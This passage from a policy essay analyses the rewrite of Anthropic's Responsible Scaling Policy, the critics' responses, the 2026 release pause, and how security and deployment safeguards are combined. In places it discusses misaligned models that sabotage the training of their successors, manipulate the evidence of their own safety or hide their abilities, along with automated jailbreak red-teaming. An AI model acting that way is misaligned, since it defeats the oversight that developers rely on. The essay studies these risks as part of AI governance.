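| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI systems themselves, through sabotage | Absent | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated research | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states, plus malicious insiders and the models themselves | Included | Expects to lead the industry, without a guarantee |

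Anthropic still addresses both tracks, describing how hard to jailbreak and how well protected against theft a model will probably need to be. But these are predictions about what a convincing argument will require, and a developer could try to make the argument another way.

The word "or" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, a developer must show that neither route makes a catastrophe significantly likelier, so excellent filters can't make up for weak security. That would be close to having two standards without the lists of controls. On the looser reading, only the overall chance of a catastrophe counts, so a developer could offset higher risk from one route with lower risk from the other.

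Another part of the policy is closer to the looser reading. Anthropic promises that if all of its close competitors could make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture" and delay its models until it does. A company with better filters but weaker security than its rivals could claim to meet that standard.

Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only as names for existing protections, such as its ASL-3 protections. For future models, it found a list of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to define what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

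### Two changes in one rewrite

Much of the public dispute was about a different change Anthropic made at the same time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strong arguments are in the recommendations.

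Anthropic replaced two standards that it had promised to meet with a single argument about risk that it mostly hasn't promised to make. A company could move to a single argument and still promise never to release a model until it had made a convincing case about total risk. It could also keep separate security and deployment standards but publish them purely as advice to the industry.

GovAI points out that a footnote in the earlier policy made an exception to the old promise, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The 2023 exception was narrower, covering only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

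The rewrite therefore mainly changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also moved SL4 security, which GovAI equates with the old ASL-4 Security Standard, from its own requirements to its recommendations for the industry. It did not lower any protection it already had.

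### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was its fear that a careful developer that paused while others carried on would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This concern is a reason to drop promises that don't depend on what rivals do, but not to merge the two tracks, since Anthropic could have recommended two standards to the industry.

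Security standards were harder than deployment standards for a company to meet alone. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible. That example overstates the difficulty of the next step, because the strictest security Anthropic now recommends is near SL4.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite, gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models within two years that would need protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

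Karnofsky also described how the two ASL-3 standards had worked inside the company, and called the deployment standard a partial success. Researchers gave priority to the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Having a public goal also made it easier to get departments with other priorities to cooperate on work the classifiers required, such as handling complaints from wrongly blocked customers and getting partners to run the same filters.

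He thought the security standard had mixed results. Some staff believed it was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the bar was lower, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without its limits on outgoing data. The company focused on a few measures that protect weights, and he worried it had neglected many small improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks.

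This evidence is useful because it comes from someone who worked on the policy full-time, though he had also been pushing for the change for about a year. It supports having a clearer security standard at least as well as having none. Staff disagreed about which attackers the standard covered, and a more precise list could have settled that.

Karnofsky also complained about the incentives the old rules created. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it might have had to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, although he didn't think it had made unreasonable decisions.

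That pressure could have an effect because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more. The results were ambiguous, partly because better models were available by the time such studies finished.

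Under the new rules, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop. It declared in November 2026 that it had met its automated research threshold, which fits Karnofsky's account. Removing the automatic stop makes such findings easier to report, but it also means they do less to change what the company does.

### What a fixed requirement gave outsiders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic had given up the most useful part of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that, for outsiders, the point of the levels was to bind the company. Anthropic would have to keep its commitments even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. He argued that a company can always find an argument that convinces itself, and that Anthropic would presumably judge its own. He asked whether readers who trusted Anthropic to do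 that would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

A fixed security requirement let outsiders check whether Anthropic was following its own policy, as the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* did. The post argued that Anthropic's model weights are only as secure as the companies that provide its computers. The ASL-3 Security Standard committed Anthropic to resist corporate espionage, which the post took to include espionage by teams at those companies. The post concluded that Anthropic probably could not resist such teams and was therefore probably breaking its policy.

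Anthropic could dispute each step, and one of its senior security staff responded to the post. But the critic made a specific accusation without seeing the company's defenses, by comparing the published standard with what outsiders know about cloud computing. If the policy had required only a strong argument about total risk, the critic would have had to rebut the whole argument, including any parts that Anthropic had redacted.

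Outsiders lost less at the higher levels than this example might suggest. GovAI notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so there was no equivalent text to compare with its practice. Anthropic could also change the ASL-3 Security Standard, and it narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders shortly before putting it into effect. Critics can still hold Anthropic to its promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

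Anthropic recognizes the problem of judging its own arguments. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough. For now, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

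Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version of a risk report only in certain cases, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticize the reasoning but can't block a model. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a government with the power to block releases could use it as leverage for other purposes.

GovAI's researchers at first disliked the rewrite but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy, and preferred an honest account of what it would do. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for breaking its commitments openly now rather than quietly later.

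### A pause without a rule

Mowshowitz had feared that without a rule, Anthropic might stop preparing for a pause or even considering one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause when its policy did not require it to, and on November 30 it did so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

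Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. It does not resolve Mowshowitz's objection, because Anthropic decides for itself when it has made enough progress. Delaying a release also does not prevent theft of the weights. Under version 2.2, inadequate security could have stopped training as well.

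### One limit or two

The formula for harmful accesses can show what a company gains and loses by combining the tracks. Suppose society can tolerate 30 harmful accesses a year. One approach limits the total to 30. The other limits each route to 20, perhaps because separate teams set the limits and each considered only its own route.

| Company | Through the product | Through theft | Total | One limit of 30 | Two limits of 20 |
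|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 2 | 27 | Passes | Fails |
| B | 18 | 18 | 36 | Fails | Passes |

Company A is safer than company B, but only A fails the two-limit test. To pass, A would have to make its filters stricter and turn away more honest customers, while B could continue unchanged with a higher total. If these numbers are reliable, a single limit on the total is better. Lowering the separate limits to 15 would keep the total of any company that passes within 30, but A would still fail despite its low total.

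The case for two limits is that nobody should trust these numbers very much. Company A can test its filters by paying people to attack them. It can't test its chance of losing the weights this way, so its estimate of 2 harmful accesses through theft might come from a guess that the yearly chance of a leak is 0.2 percent and that a leak would reach 1,000 people. If the true chance is 5 percent, theft accounts for 50 accesses and the total is 75. A company under commercial pressure could easily pass a single limit by choosing a lower guess.

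A security standard like RAND's avoids this problem because it requires a company to build defenses against a given class of attacker, whatever the company believes about the chance of theft. Outsiders can also ask about those defenses without first agreeing on how likely an attack is or how much harm it would cause.

A single argument covers threats that fit neither track better than separate standards do. For example, a company could meet both a security and a deployment standard while its own model sabotages the training of the next one. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic wants developers to consider that a deceptive model might have manipulated the evidence of its own safety. Developers can address this possibility in an overall argument, whereas a fixed list of controls helps only if its writers anticipated the problem.

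### What the risk reports keep separate

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the security, deployment and alignment safeguards for each model it covers and discuss how well they work. Anthropic then reaches its conclusions by threat rather than by type of safeguard. It estimates the risk that remains from each threat after all of its safeguards, and gives an overall assessment.

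According to Mowshowitz, the first report, from February 2026, was 104 pages long and covered four threats: non-novel weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. In it, Anthropic still used the AI Safety Levels to describe its existing protections.

In the August report, Anthropic based its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. An appendix covers weight security separately, but the report's conclusions about misalignment combine weight security with monitoring, code review and evidence about the model's behavior.

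The tracks are more clearly separate in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has different goals for security, alignment, misuse safeguards and policy. The red-teaming goal that the company completed in October was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding them. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026.

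That goal was specific enough to check, though Anthropic did the checking itself. The goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also aims to improve its security broadly by July 2027. It calls these targets public goals, not hard commitments, so missing a security goal would be embarrassing but would not by itself stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

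### Frameworks that keep the split

Google still recommends a RAND level for security at most of its thresholds and uses a safety case for deployment. Anthropic now in effect uses the safety-case approach for both.

OpenAI's framework also keeps separate lists of security controls, misuse safeguards and misalignment safeguards. Separate lists make it easier to ask whether each one is complete, but they don't guarantee that OpenAI will answer publicly. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient, without discussing theft of the model's weights.

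The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, keeps security and deployment safeguards separate but also requires an overall judgment of risk. Companies that sign it follow its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which include filters and staged release, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations. Under Commitment 6, a company has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. A model is exempt from that commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Under Commitment 4, the company has to decide whether the model's remaining risks are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, as have Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic still has to account for its security separately in Europe.
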